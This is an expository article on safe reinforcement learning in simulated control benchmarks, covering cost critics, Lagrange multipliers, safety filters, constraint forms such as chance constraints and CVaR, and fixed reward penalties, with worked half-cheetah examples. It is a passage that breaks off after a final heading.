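# Safe reinforcement learning with auxiliary safety networks in control benchmarks

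## Constrained control tasks and the networks added to make them safe

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot, while keeping to limits on what it may do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined it as learning to maximise long-run reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The limits are usually concrete, such as a speed cap, a zone the robot must stay out of, or a fragile object it must not touch. Many methods enforce them by training a second neural network alongside the one that controls the robot. Researchers compare these methods on simulated control tasks, often older tasks with a limit added.

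### A robot that must run, but not too fast

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation of one of these older tasks, describes a two-dimensional running robot with nine body parts. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the program receives the robot's *state*, which here is 17 numbers made up of eight positions and angles and nine velocities. It responds with an *action*, six torques between −1 and 1 for the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, which is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and nothing the robot does can end it early.

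The *policy* is the network that chooses actions. Given a state, it outputs a probability for each possible action, written π(a|s). The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, so a robot that holds 3 metres per second throughout has a return of about 3,000, minus an effort penalty of at most 600. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control engineers say "controller" instead of "agent" and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. In safe reinforcement learning, "cost" has a narrower meaning, explained below.

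Learning is hard because consequences arrive late. A badly timed torque at step 10 may trip the robot at step 40, and the reward at step 10 gives no hint of it. The usual remedy is to learn a *value function*, the return to expect from a state if the policy carries on as it is:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Here E is the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (five seconds for the half-cheetah) counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

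*Actor-critic* training combines these pieces. The actor is the policy; the critic is a second network that estimates the value function. After each batch of experience, the algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. It could judge each action by the return that followed, without a critic, but that return is noisy. According to *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024), algorithms use a critic because replacing a single sampled return with an expected one makes training more stable and reduces the data it needs.

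### The cost signal and the budget

The constrained version of the task keeps the same robot and reward but adds a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks set this limit at half the top speed the robot reached when trained without a limit for a million steps, using the common actor-critic algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). For the half-cheetah, the limit is 3.2096 metres per second. Each step above the limit produces a *cost* of 1, and every other step a cost of 0. Running faster still earns more reward, so the reward and the cost conflict. Tasks of this kind are still in use. For example, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) includes speed-limited running among its tests.

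A *cost budget*, d, limits the total cost of an episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) sets it at 25 for four related robots. On the half-cheetah, the same budget would allow 25 steps of speeding, or 1.25 seconds in a 50-second run.

A control problem with a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. For an episode of T steps and a single cost c, the objective is:

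maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]
subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(T−1)] ≤ d

The constraint applies to an average across episodes, so a policy that speeds for 50 steps in half of its episodes and never in the other half exactly meets a budget of 25. This is one reason some researchers prefer limits on the probability of a violation or on every state.

What a cost budget allows depends on whether the costs are discounted. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, writes both sums over an endless run with discounting, as do Gu and colleagues. With γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 on every step adds up to 100, so a discounted budget of 25 would let the robot speed a quarter of the time. The same budget without discounting, over 1,000 steps, allows 2.5%. Anyone comparing budgets across papers has to check which sum each one uses.

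### What the added networks put out, and when they act

An *auxiliary safety network* is any network trained alongside the policy to predict cost or danger, set a penalty, or correct actions. These networks differ in what they output and when that output takes effect.

| Output | Usual name | Effect | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost of following the current policy | Cost critic | Steers the policy's updates | During training |
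| Danger of a state or action | Safety critic, danger predictor | Lowers the learning signal, or vetoes an action | During training, at each action, or both |
| Penalty weight on cost | Multiplier network | Sets how heavily cost counts in an update | During training |
| Corrected action | Learned safety filter | Replaces the policy's proposal | At each action, and also in training if the policy learns with the filter in place |

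A cost critic is a value function for cost instead of reward, and it can be small. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses separate networks for the actor, the reward critic and the cost critic, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. On the paper's simplest driving task, where the input is 28 numbers, the cost critic has about 6,000 adjustable weights. For each action, the training algorithm takes the reward advantage and subtracts the cost advantage multiplied by λ. This λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the policy exceeds its cost budget and falls when the policy is within it.

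In most methods, the multiplier λ is a single number and needs no network. But if each state has its own constraint, each state also needs its own λ. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to supply these values. They report that the standard multiplier update causes severe oscillations in this setting because the network generalises, so an overshoot in one state spreads to nearby states. To address this, they add a quadratic penalty to the objective and train the network towards a fixed target at each update, as in supervised learning.

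Once training ends, an engineer can delete a cost critic or a multiplier network and run the policy by itself, but a *safety filter* has to stay. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines it as an automatic process that monitors proposed actions and changes them where necessary to keep the agent out of "no-win scenarios". For example, if the half-cheetah is running at 3.2 metres per second with a hind leg already driving hard, there may be no set of torques that keeps the next step under the limit. The robot has not yet broken the rule, but it is no longer in a *feasible state*, meaning a state from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A filter therefore has to step in before a violation occurs, which requires some prediction of where the present motion leads.

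A cost of 0 or 1 makes such a prediction hard to learn, because a robot moving at 3.2 metres per second and a robot standing still both score 0. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns its filter from logged data, expresses the speed limit as a margin instead. The margin is the permitted speed minus the actual speed, so it shrinks as the robot approaches the limit.

### Safe afterwards, or safe while learning

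The "and/or" in García and Fernández's definition joins two requirements that people often confuse: that the finished policy be safe, and that no harm occur while it learns. A million training steps on the half-cheetah make 1,000 episodes. Suppose a policy speeds at every step of the first 200 episodes and stays within a cost budget of 25 per episode after that. It would look safe to anyone who checked only the final episodes, but it would have accumulated a cost of 200,000 in the first 200. A policy that stayed within the budget from the start would accumulate at most 25,000 over the whole run. Speeding does no damage in a simulator, but a real machine might not have survived to episode 200.

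In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for counting cost over the whole of training because they expected more training to move from simulators to the real world. They also pointed out that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to keep them acceptable during exploration.

Harmless training can also produce a policy that is unsafe by itself. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes drones flying through mazes with a safety layer that corrects the policy's accelerations. In one test, partially trained policies continued learning in flight. Roughly two thirds of the accelerations proposed by the policy with the layer violated the constraint, but every acceleration the drone applied satisfied it, so the policy was safe only in combination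 with the layer.

### Two parts of the lost return

A robot that obeys a speed limit will usually collect less reward than one that ignores it. Let U be the return of the best unconstrained policy, S the return of the best policy that obeys the constraint, and L the return of the policy that a method learns. The total loss, U − L, has two sources. The constraint itself accounts for U − S, and the gap between the learned policy and the best constrained one accounts for S − L.

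price of the constraint = U − S
shortfall of the method = S − L
total return lost = (U − S) + (S − L) = U − L

Imposing the constraint can lower the best possible return by an amount that depends only on the task, so no algorithm can reduce this loss. The loss can't be negative, because the constraint only removes policies from the choice. A learned policy may also fall short of the best return possible under the constraint, depending on the method and how much it was trained. This shortfall can be negative only if the policy breaks the constraint, so a surprisingly high return is a reason to check for violations.

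For the half-cheetah, a speed limit of 3.21, set at half of PPO's top speed, implies a top speed of about 6.42. As a rough estimate, if the robot could hold that speed for a whole 1,000-step episode, ignoring effort and the time it takes to speed up and slow down, U would be about 6,420. With a budget of 25, the best the robot could do is run 975 steps at the limit and 25 at full speed, so S is about 3,290 and U − S is about 3,130. A method whose policy keeps within budget and returns 2,700 has a shortfall of 590 and a total loss of 3,720. The true S must be somewhat lower, if only because the robot's speed varies within each stride, so its average has to be below the limit. U is even less certain, because a stronger algorithm that discovered a faster gait would increase U − S even if the limit stayed the same. Measured losses are uncertain too, because researchers seldom know either optimum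 and have to use the best policies they have found.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter preserves the best achievable task performance in the long run. The shortfall therefore goes to zero, but the performance lost to the safety requirement itself remains. The guarantee does not cover an overcautious filter, which also blocks harmless actions.

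### Origins

The formalism is older than deep learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The chapter list from the book's publisher, Routledge, pairs linear programs with a Lagrangian approach for several ways of adding up cost. The linear programs work with the share of time the controller spends on each combination of state and action, which is practical for a small queue. Dividing each of the half-cheetah's 17 state variables into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, so later researchers kept the Lagrangian idea and used networks for the estimates. In their survey, García and Fernández then sorted the methods of its day into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change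 how it explores, though they conceded that changing the first also alters the second.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built an early learned danger predictor to address a failure in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a learned function Q to score actions and take the one that scores highest. A DQN trains on a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of the catastrophe drop out of the store, the network loses what it had learned from them, and the policy drifts back toward the catastrophe. In a toy task, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always walking uphill.

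Their remedy was a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe the algorithm files the k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and F trains on equal numbers of both, however rare catastrophes have become. The value that Q learns to match then becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where s′ is the next state and λ is a fixed "fear factor" rather than a multiplier that adapts. F acts only during training. On the hill, with k at 5 and λ at 40, every version with the fear network stopped dying within 14 runs. Balancing a pole on a cart proved harder. In the bad runs F gave warning only in the last five moves before a fall, too late to recover, and the authors widened k to 20. The warning has to come while the state is still feasible.

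On the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fear network raised the score but left the number of deaths about the same. The authors suspect that the policy was trading lives for points, which a fixed penalty does not rule out. They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε of average reward per step. With λ at 40, as on the hill, this bound is informative only if ε is below 1 in 40.

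Researchers still disagree about how many auxiliary components a task needs. Some hold that a well-chosen penalty in the reward is enough, without an extra network. Others want the limit stated as a cost budget, which a cost critic and a multiplier enforce during training. Those most concerned with harm during training would have a safety critic predict danger and correct each action before the robot carries it out. Some would separate safety from the task by training a filter for the robot that can be used with any policy.

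## What a safety constraint can require

A cost budget limits the average cost, but a constraint can also limit how often violations occur, limit how bad the worst episodes are, or rule out violations entirely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of constraint and works out how they relate. The form determines which policies count as safe and what an auxiliary network has to learn to predict.

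### Five ways to write the limit

Let C be the total cost of one episode, which varies because starting positions differ and the policy picks actions with some randomness. The usual CMDP constraint limits its average:

E[C] ≤ d

A *chance constraint* instead limits the share of episodes that may go over budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

With δ at 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may have a cost above d. A related constraint requires the robot to stay out of unsafe states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, so an episode with even one unsafe step counts as a failure.

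*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The constraint is:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du ≤ d, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 by running a trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a quantity measured at each step, such as velocity, to account for both how far and how often the robot exceeds a speed limit.

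A constraint can also apply separately at every step t, with its own limit ξ_t:

E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t for every t

This is still an average over episodes, but a cautious stretch can no longer offset a reckless one. Ray and colleagues mention a version that sets a limit at every state.

The strictest constraints hold with probability one, or "almost surely". They may still allow a budget, P(C ≤ d) = 1, or they may forbid failure altogether:

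P(s_t is outside the failure set for every t) = 1

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the cost budget is 25. Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. On the half-cheetah, A would briefly exceed the speed limit in every run. B would usually obey the limit, but would exceed it for half of one run in twenty.

| What the constraint limits | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy by this measure |
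|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | Tie |
| Probability of costing more than 25 | 0% | 5% | A |
| Probability of any cost at all | 100% | 5% | B |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 | A |
| Expected cost at each step, if violations fall evenly over 1,000 steps | 0.025 | 0.025 | Tie |
| Budget of 25 with probability one | Met | Broken | A |
| No violation with probability one | Broken | Broken | Neither is acceptable |

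Under the average constraint both policies are acceptable, so the one with the higher return is preferred, however small the difference. The two chance constraints give opposite results because one sets a budget of 25 and the other a budget of zero. A never meets the zero budget, while B meets it in 95% of episodes. A chance constraint also doesn't account for severity, so B's violation rate would be 5% whether its bad episodes had a total cost of 26 or 1,000.

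The CVaR results depend on α. For the worst 10% of episodes, B's CVaR falls to 250 because half of those episodes have zero cost. The per-step results depend on when the costs occur. If A always sped during its first 25 steps, its expected cost at each of those steps would be 1, which would violate a limit of 0.1 per step.

### How the forms relate

If no episode exceeds the budget, the CVaR is within budget. If the CVaR is within budget, so is the average, and at most a fraction α of episodes go over. Neither implication holds in reverse. An average puts a loose limit on bad episodes, because a nonnegative cost with a mean of 25 can reach 500 in at most 25/500, or 5%, of episodes. Policy B reaches this limit. A chance constraint puts an even looser limit on the average. If 5% of episodes may exceed 25 and an episode can cost up to 1,000, the average can be as high as 73.75.

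Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of safety constraint, which do not include CVaR. They prove that a tight enough limit on an average enforces a chance constraint, since the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. They state the theorem for the per-step form, but the inequality in the proof concerns the expected total.

They also present the per-step form as more general, on the grounds that a cumulative budget can be converted into it. The conversion works only if "limit" is read loosely, because the limit at each step in their proof is the unspent budget, which depends on the policy and, for constraints that hold with probability one, on the episode so far. But they define the per-step form with one number for each step, set in advance, and fixed numbers can't reproduce a budget. For example, in a two-step episode with a budget of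 1, the agent may spend 1 at either step and 0 at the other. Fixed limits that allow both options must be at least 1 at each step, so they would also allow the agent to spend 1 twice.

Replacing a chance constraint with a tight limit on the average number of unsafe steps can also be needlessly strict. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit that is enough to keep whole episodes safe with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. Policy B satisfies the chance constraint, since 95% of its episodes have no unsafe steps, yet its average is 500 times the limit. They show that, for long episodes, using this limit instead of the chance constraint lowers the best achievable return by at most about λδ, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the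 limit. The loss can therefore be large when the limit is hard to satisfy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable average constraint can imply the probabilistic one without being equivalent to it.

### What a network must predict

Expected cost is the easiest of these quantities to learn. The expected cost from now on is the cost of this step plus the expected cost from the next state onward, the same kind of recursion used to train reward critics. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) cites this simplicity as the advantage of constraints on expected cost.

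For a chance constraint, the network must predict a probability of failure. If the constraint concerns a budget, that probability also depends on the cost the episode has already accumulated. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) warns that small model errors can change whether a policy appears to satisfy such a constraint. In the extreme case of Policy A, raising the cost of every episode from 25 to 26 increases the average by only 4%, but increases the probability of going over budget from 0 to 100%.

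A constraint that forbids any violation requires a critic that predicts the worst moment still to come. Tetteh and Fleming train such a critic towards the larger of the present violation (0 or 1) and the discounted prediction for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur 20 steps ahead gives a value of about 0.82, and later violations do not increase it.

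CVaR requires the distribution of future costs, or at least its upper end. The method in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, uses one network for the mean and another for the variance. It then treats the costs as normally distributed:

CVaR_α ≈ mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × standard deviation

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.05, the factor in brackets is about 2.06. The estimate replaces the mean in the policy's updates and in setting the multiplier.

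Yang and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding one hazard, with a cost limit of 15. SAC-Lagrangian, a comparable method that predicts only the mean, had an average cost of 14.3 over 300 test runs, but its worst tenth averaged 141.8. The other 270 runs averaged only about 0.1, so its costs were distributed much like policy B's. Without any constraint, the underlying algorithm had a higher average cost, 21.7, but a much lower worst-tenth mean, 56.5. Each method had only three training runs, so one bad training run could explain the difference. WCSAC with α = 0.1 had a worst-tenth mean of 14.3. Its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian and −20.1 for a random policy.

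The normal curve fits poorly when costs fall into two clusters. Policy B has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 109, so the formula gives a worst-5% mean of about 250, half the true figure. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the two networks with one that learns quantiles. Given a fraction such as 0.97, the network predicts the cost that 97% of outcomes stay below, and averaging its predictions over the top α gives the CVaR. In a toy task with two clusters of costs, the normal-curve version exceeded its limit for the worst 10% of outcomes, while the quantile version met it.

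Even a flexible critic can be wrong early in training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* points out that WCSAC sets its penalty using the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the worst cases leaves the penalty too low. The paper's method instead adjusts the penalty using the measured costs of completed episodes.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A policy that sees only the robot's body can't tell how much of the budget is left. At step 500, the half-cheetah's 17 state variables may be identical whether the episode has cost 2 or 24, although the second case calls for more caution. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent fraction of the budget, z, as another state variable. Without discounting, it follows

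z₀ = 1, z_(t+1) = z_t − c_t/d

While z is zero or more, the policy receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, the policy instead receives a fixed penalty, −n, at every step. Policy A ends each episode at z = 0 and is never penalised. In policy B's bad episodes, z falls to −19.

This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so a standard reward critic can learn both the value of the task and the risk of exceeding the safety budget, without a separate cost critic or multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy still has a finite expected score, that policy stays within budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so.

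In practice, n has to be finite. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which the paper attributes to numerical problems. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the safety budget. The method also doesn't address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), changes the starting budget during training to reduce these violations. Later work surveyed in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to constraints that must hold at every step and to other risk measures.

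### Is an average good enough?

The arguments for constraining average cost are mainly practical. The average can be measured from logged costs and adjusted by changing the budget or the cost of an event. If a crash is assigned a cost of 10,000, a budget of 25 allows at most one crash per 400 episodes on average. The average is also easy to train on because averages add. Wachi and colleagues note that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value function of their weighted sum is the same weighted sum of their separate value functions. Ray and colleagues, who are sometimes cited in defence of the average, argue for constraints in general and list chance constraints and CVaR as extensions of the same framework.

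An average is hard to measure when the costs are rare and large. Twenty test episodes of policy B have a 36% chance of including no bad ones, which would give a measured average of 0. With 100 episodes, the standard error is still about 11. Stricter requirements are even harder to check. Observing 300 episodes without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 1% (at 95% confidence), and no number of episodes can show that the rate is zero. A proof that holds "with high probability" may not cover individual episodes either. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the phrase describes the chance that every policy chosen during learning meets its limit on *expected* cost.

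Chen and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost can permit violations in every episode, as with policy A in the example, when a single collision may be unacceptable for a self-driving car. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* objects to rare catastrophes, as with policy B, and requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. How the policies compare depends largely on whether the harm adds up. Over 1,000 episodes, both incur a total cost of about 25,000. If that cost represents motor wear, they may be equally bad. But if a long burst of speed would destroy the robot, they differ in an important way that the average doesn't show.

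*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that optimising a controller under a chance constraint may make it fail in some episodes, because failing lowers the quantity being minimised. In one test, that quantity averaged 16.38 in safe episodes and only 0.96 in unsafe ones. When performance was optimised only over the safe episodes, the average in unsafe episodes rose to 6.85. Requirements that must hold with probability one avoid this problem, but Wachi and colleagues note that they usually reduce the reward.

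A stricter constraint may also fail to produce a safer policy. Tetteh and Fleming tried several on a navigation task with many hazards, including quantile critics and a remaining-budget variable. None of the settings they plotted brought the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes within the budget of 25. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but this cost stayed above about 130. On the speed-limited half-cheetah, however, a version of their method that penalised only the mean cost kept the worst 10% within budget in all three training runs. Across their eight tasks, control of the worst episodes was associated with policies that could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in return. All of the successes were in running tasks and all of the failures in navigation, so the tests can't show whether this ability or some other difference between the two kinds of task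 explains the results.

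## The case for a penalty in the reward and no extra network

The simplest way to handle a safety limit is to change the reward and leave the rest of the training alone. At each step, the designer subtracts the cost c, multiplied by a fixed weight w, from the task reward r:

r′ = r − wc

An ordinary algorithm then maximises r′. Alternatively, the designer can end the episode at a violation, so that the policy gets no reward from the remaining steps.

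The main argument for both methods is that they need fewer parts. The reward critic learns the value of r′ directly, so the designer doesn't have to fit a cost critic. The penalty weight never changes, so the policy has a fixed objective, whereas a policy and a Lagrange multiplier keep changing in response to each other. Any algorithm that maximises a reward can train the policy, and the trained policy needs no other component to run. In *CaT*, a paper on training walking robots, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) argue that constrained methods often save work on the reward only by adding critics and extra terms to the policy's objective, and that multipliers are often unstable.

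On the speed-limited half-cheetah, a rough calculation is enough to choose the penalty weight w. Running at 6.42 metres per second instead of 3.21 earns about 3.21 more reward per step and incurs a cost of 1. The best policy therefore always exceeds the limit if w is below 3.21 and never does if w is above it. With w at 5, the best policy has a return of about 3,210 at zero cost, only 80 (2.4%) less than the best policy under a budget of 25. But no weight makes the robot exceed the limit for exactly the 25 steps that this budget allows.

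### Which policies a weight can select

Suppose the budget is 25 and only three policies are available, given as (return, cost): X (100, 60), Y (80, 25) and Z (20, 0). Y is the best policy within budget. Under the penalty, Y beats X if w is above about 0.57 (from 80 − 25w > 100 − 60w) and beats Z if w is below 2.4. The last column below shows the results if Y's return is only 50.

| Weight w | X | Y | Z | Y with return 50 |
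|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82 | 72.5 | 20 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| 1.3 | 22 | 47.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 3 | −80 | 5 | 20 | −25 |

With a return of 50, Y never has the highest score, because it needs a penalty weight above 1.43 to beat X and below 1.2 to beat Z. But a designer who picked between X and Z at random for each episode, with a 5/12 chance of X, would get an average cost of 25 and an average return of about 53.

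A plot of each policy's return against its cost shows why. Policies with equal penalised scores lie on a straight line of slope w, and maximising the score means sliding that line upward until it touches the last policy. At Y's cost of 25, the line from Z to X is at a return of 53.3. With a return of 80, Y is above that line and has the highest score when w is between 0.57 and 2.4. With a return of 50, Y is below it, and either X or Z scores higher whatever the value of w.

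An adaptive multiplier has the same limitation if the policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. When the multiplier is below 4/3, the best policy is X, which is 35 over budget, so the multiplier rises. When it is above 4/3, the best policy is Z, which is 25 under budget, so the multiplier falls. The multiplier therefore cycles around 4/3, with X chosen in 5/12 of the updates. The average cost over updates equals the budget, but training always stops on either X or Z.

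*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight solves the constrained problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in a constrained one the optimal policy may have to choose at random. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the only optimal policy randomises with probability 2/3. In the three-policy example, X, Z and every mixture of them score the same at a weight of exactly 4/3, so the score doesn't favour the mixture with a cost of 25.

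How much this matters depends on whether the constraint applies to the average or to every episode. The mixture exceeds the budget in 42% of its episodes, which an average constraint allows. If every episode has to stay within 25, Y is the best choice even with a return of 50, but a penalty weight above 4/3 yields Z, whose return is 30 lower.

A different penalty can select Y. Ray and colleagues point out that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A fixed weight still penalizes cost below that point. If the penalty applies only to cost above 25, X scores 100 − 35w, while Y keeps its 50 and Z its 20, so any weight above 1.43 selects Y. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, or P3O, uses such a penalty, and according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) a large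 enough finite weight makes it exact, although the practical version relies on estimates from samples. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. The square is almost flat just above the budget, so it barely penalizes a small overrun.

A penalty for exceeding a budget on average cost is harder to put in the reward, because the algorithm can't tell from a single step whether the average is over budget. It has to estimate that average, often with a cost critic. Sauté RL avoids the critic, but enforces the budget in each episode instead of on average.

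### Ending the episode at a violation

Ending the episode once the cost passes 25 can also make Y the higher-return choice. If X earns its return and incurs its cost evenly, it stops about 5/12 of the way through with a return of about 42, less than Y's 50.

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) treat termination as a method in its own right. Like Sauté RL, their method tracks the cost in the state, but once the cost exceeds the budget, the agent moves to a final state with a fixed reward. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, they prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy for the terminated problem is also best for the original constrained problem. They also show that termination can speed up learning when entering a forbidden state is the only kind of violation, because the learner never has to explore past those states. If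 500 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the worst-case return lost during learning is about half as large as without termination.

The final reward has to be low because the reward lost by stopping depends on how much of the episode remains. A half-cheetah that breaks the limit at step 400 gives up about 1,930 in future reward, but one that breaks it on the last step gives up nothing. If the reward is a negated tracking error, it never exceeds zero, and a policy could gain by crashing early.

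The more serious problem is that an untrained policy may visit too few states to learn. Sun and colleagues call this "limited state visitation" and add a context model to help the policy generalise from the states it does visit. In their experiments, they also make the constraint stricter by allowing no violations on tasks that originally had a budget for them.

Chane-Sane and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing ending with a probability. For each constraint i, they divide the size of the violation by a running average of the largest recent violations, cap the result at 1, and multiply it by a maximum probability pᵢ. The largest of these values, δ, is the probability of termination. The simulation carries on, but the algorithm multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For example, a violation half as large as the running average, with pᵢ at 0.25, gives a δ of 0.125. Ten such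 steps would leave later rewards with 26% of their original weight. Adding this to PPO requires changing only a few lines of code.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set pᵢ to 1 for collisions and foot impacts, and for the other constraints raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Over four training runs on flat ground, the average return was 682.9, and at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. N-P3O, a constrained method that needs extra critics, had a return of 593.2 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. Plain termination had a return of 0. The real robot later climbed stairs and a high platform with a policy trained this way. This is good evidence that a method without a safety network can handle many constraints at once, although it comes from the method's own developers and only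 one robot.

Later work has kept the idea. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses it to catch and steady a tumbling object, partly because good behaviour elsewhere in an episode can't offset a hard impact. The paper also notes that each constraint has one scale for the whole task. A violation that is small for the capture phase could therefore have little effect in a later phase where it matters more. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies future reward by exp(−λ × violation), which is smoother but again requires choosing a weight, λ.

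### Two objections to a fixed weight

Ray and colleagues object first that a designer can't work out the right weight from the safety requirement before training. If the weight is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. The right weight also depends on units. Measuring the half-cheetah's reward in kilometres per hour would raise the threshold from 3.21 to about 11.6 without changing what counts as safe. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports the same effect in a task with holes to avoid, where a lower cost for falling in required a larger weight.

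The designer can search for the penalty weight. If training always finds the best policy for each weight, raising the weight can never raise that policy's cost, so the designer can start with one weight that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly try a value in between. A multiplier automates a similar search within a single run. Somebody also has to pick the budget, but a budget of 25 speeding steps means the same thing for a new robot or a faster gait, whereas the weight has to be found again. Training is also less orderly in practice. In a navigation task with lava, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0 to 1, and even 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to the lava. Applying the weights to the advantages instead of the rewards gave more gradual control.

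The second objection is that a fixed weight doesn't keep the robot safe during training. This is true, but multipliers have the same problem. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that a multiplier method usually ended within its limit but exceeded it during training, including a spike in constraint cost when a four-legged robot learned to run. This may not matter to a designer who trains only in simulation, but neither method is enough by itself for training on a real machine.

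### What happened when researchers varied the weight

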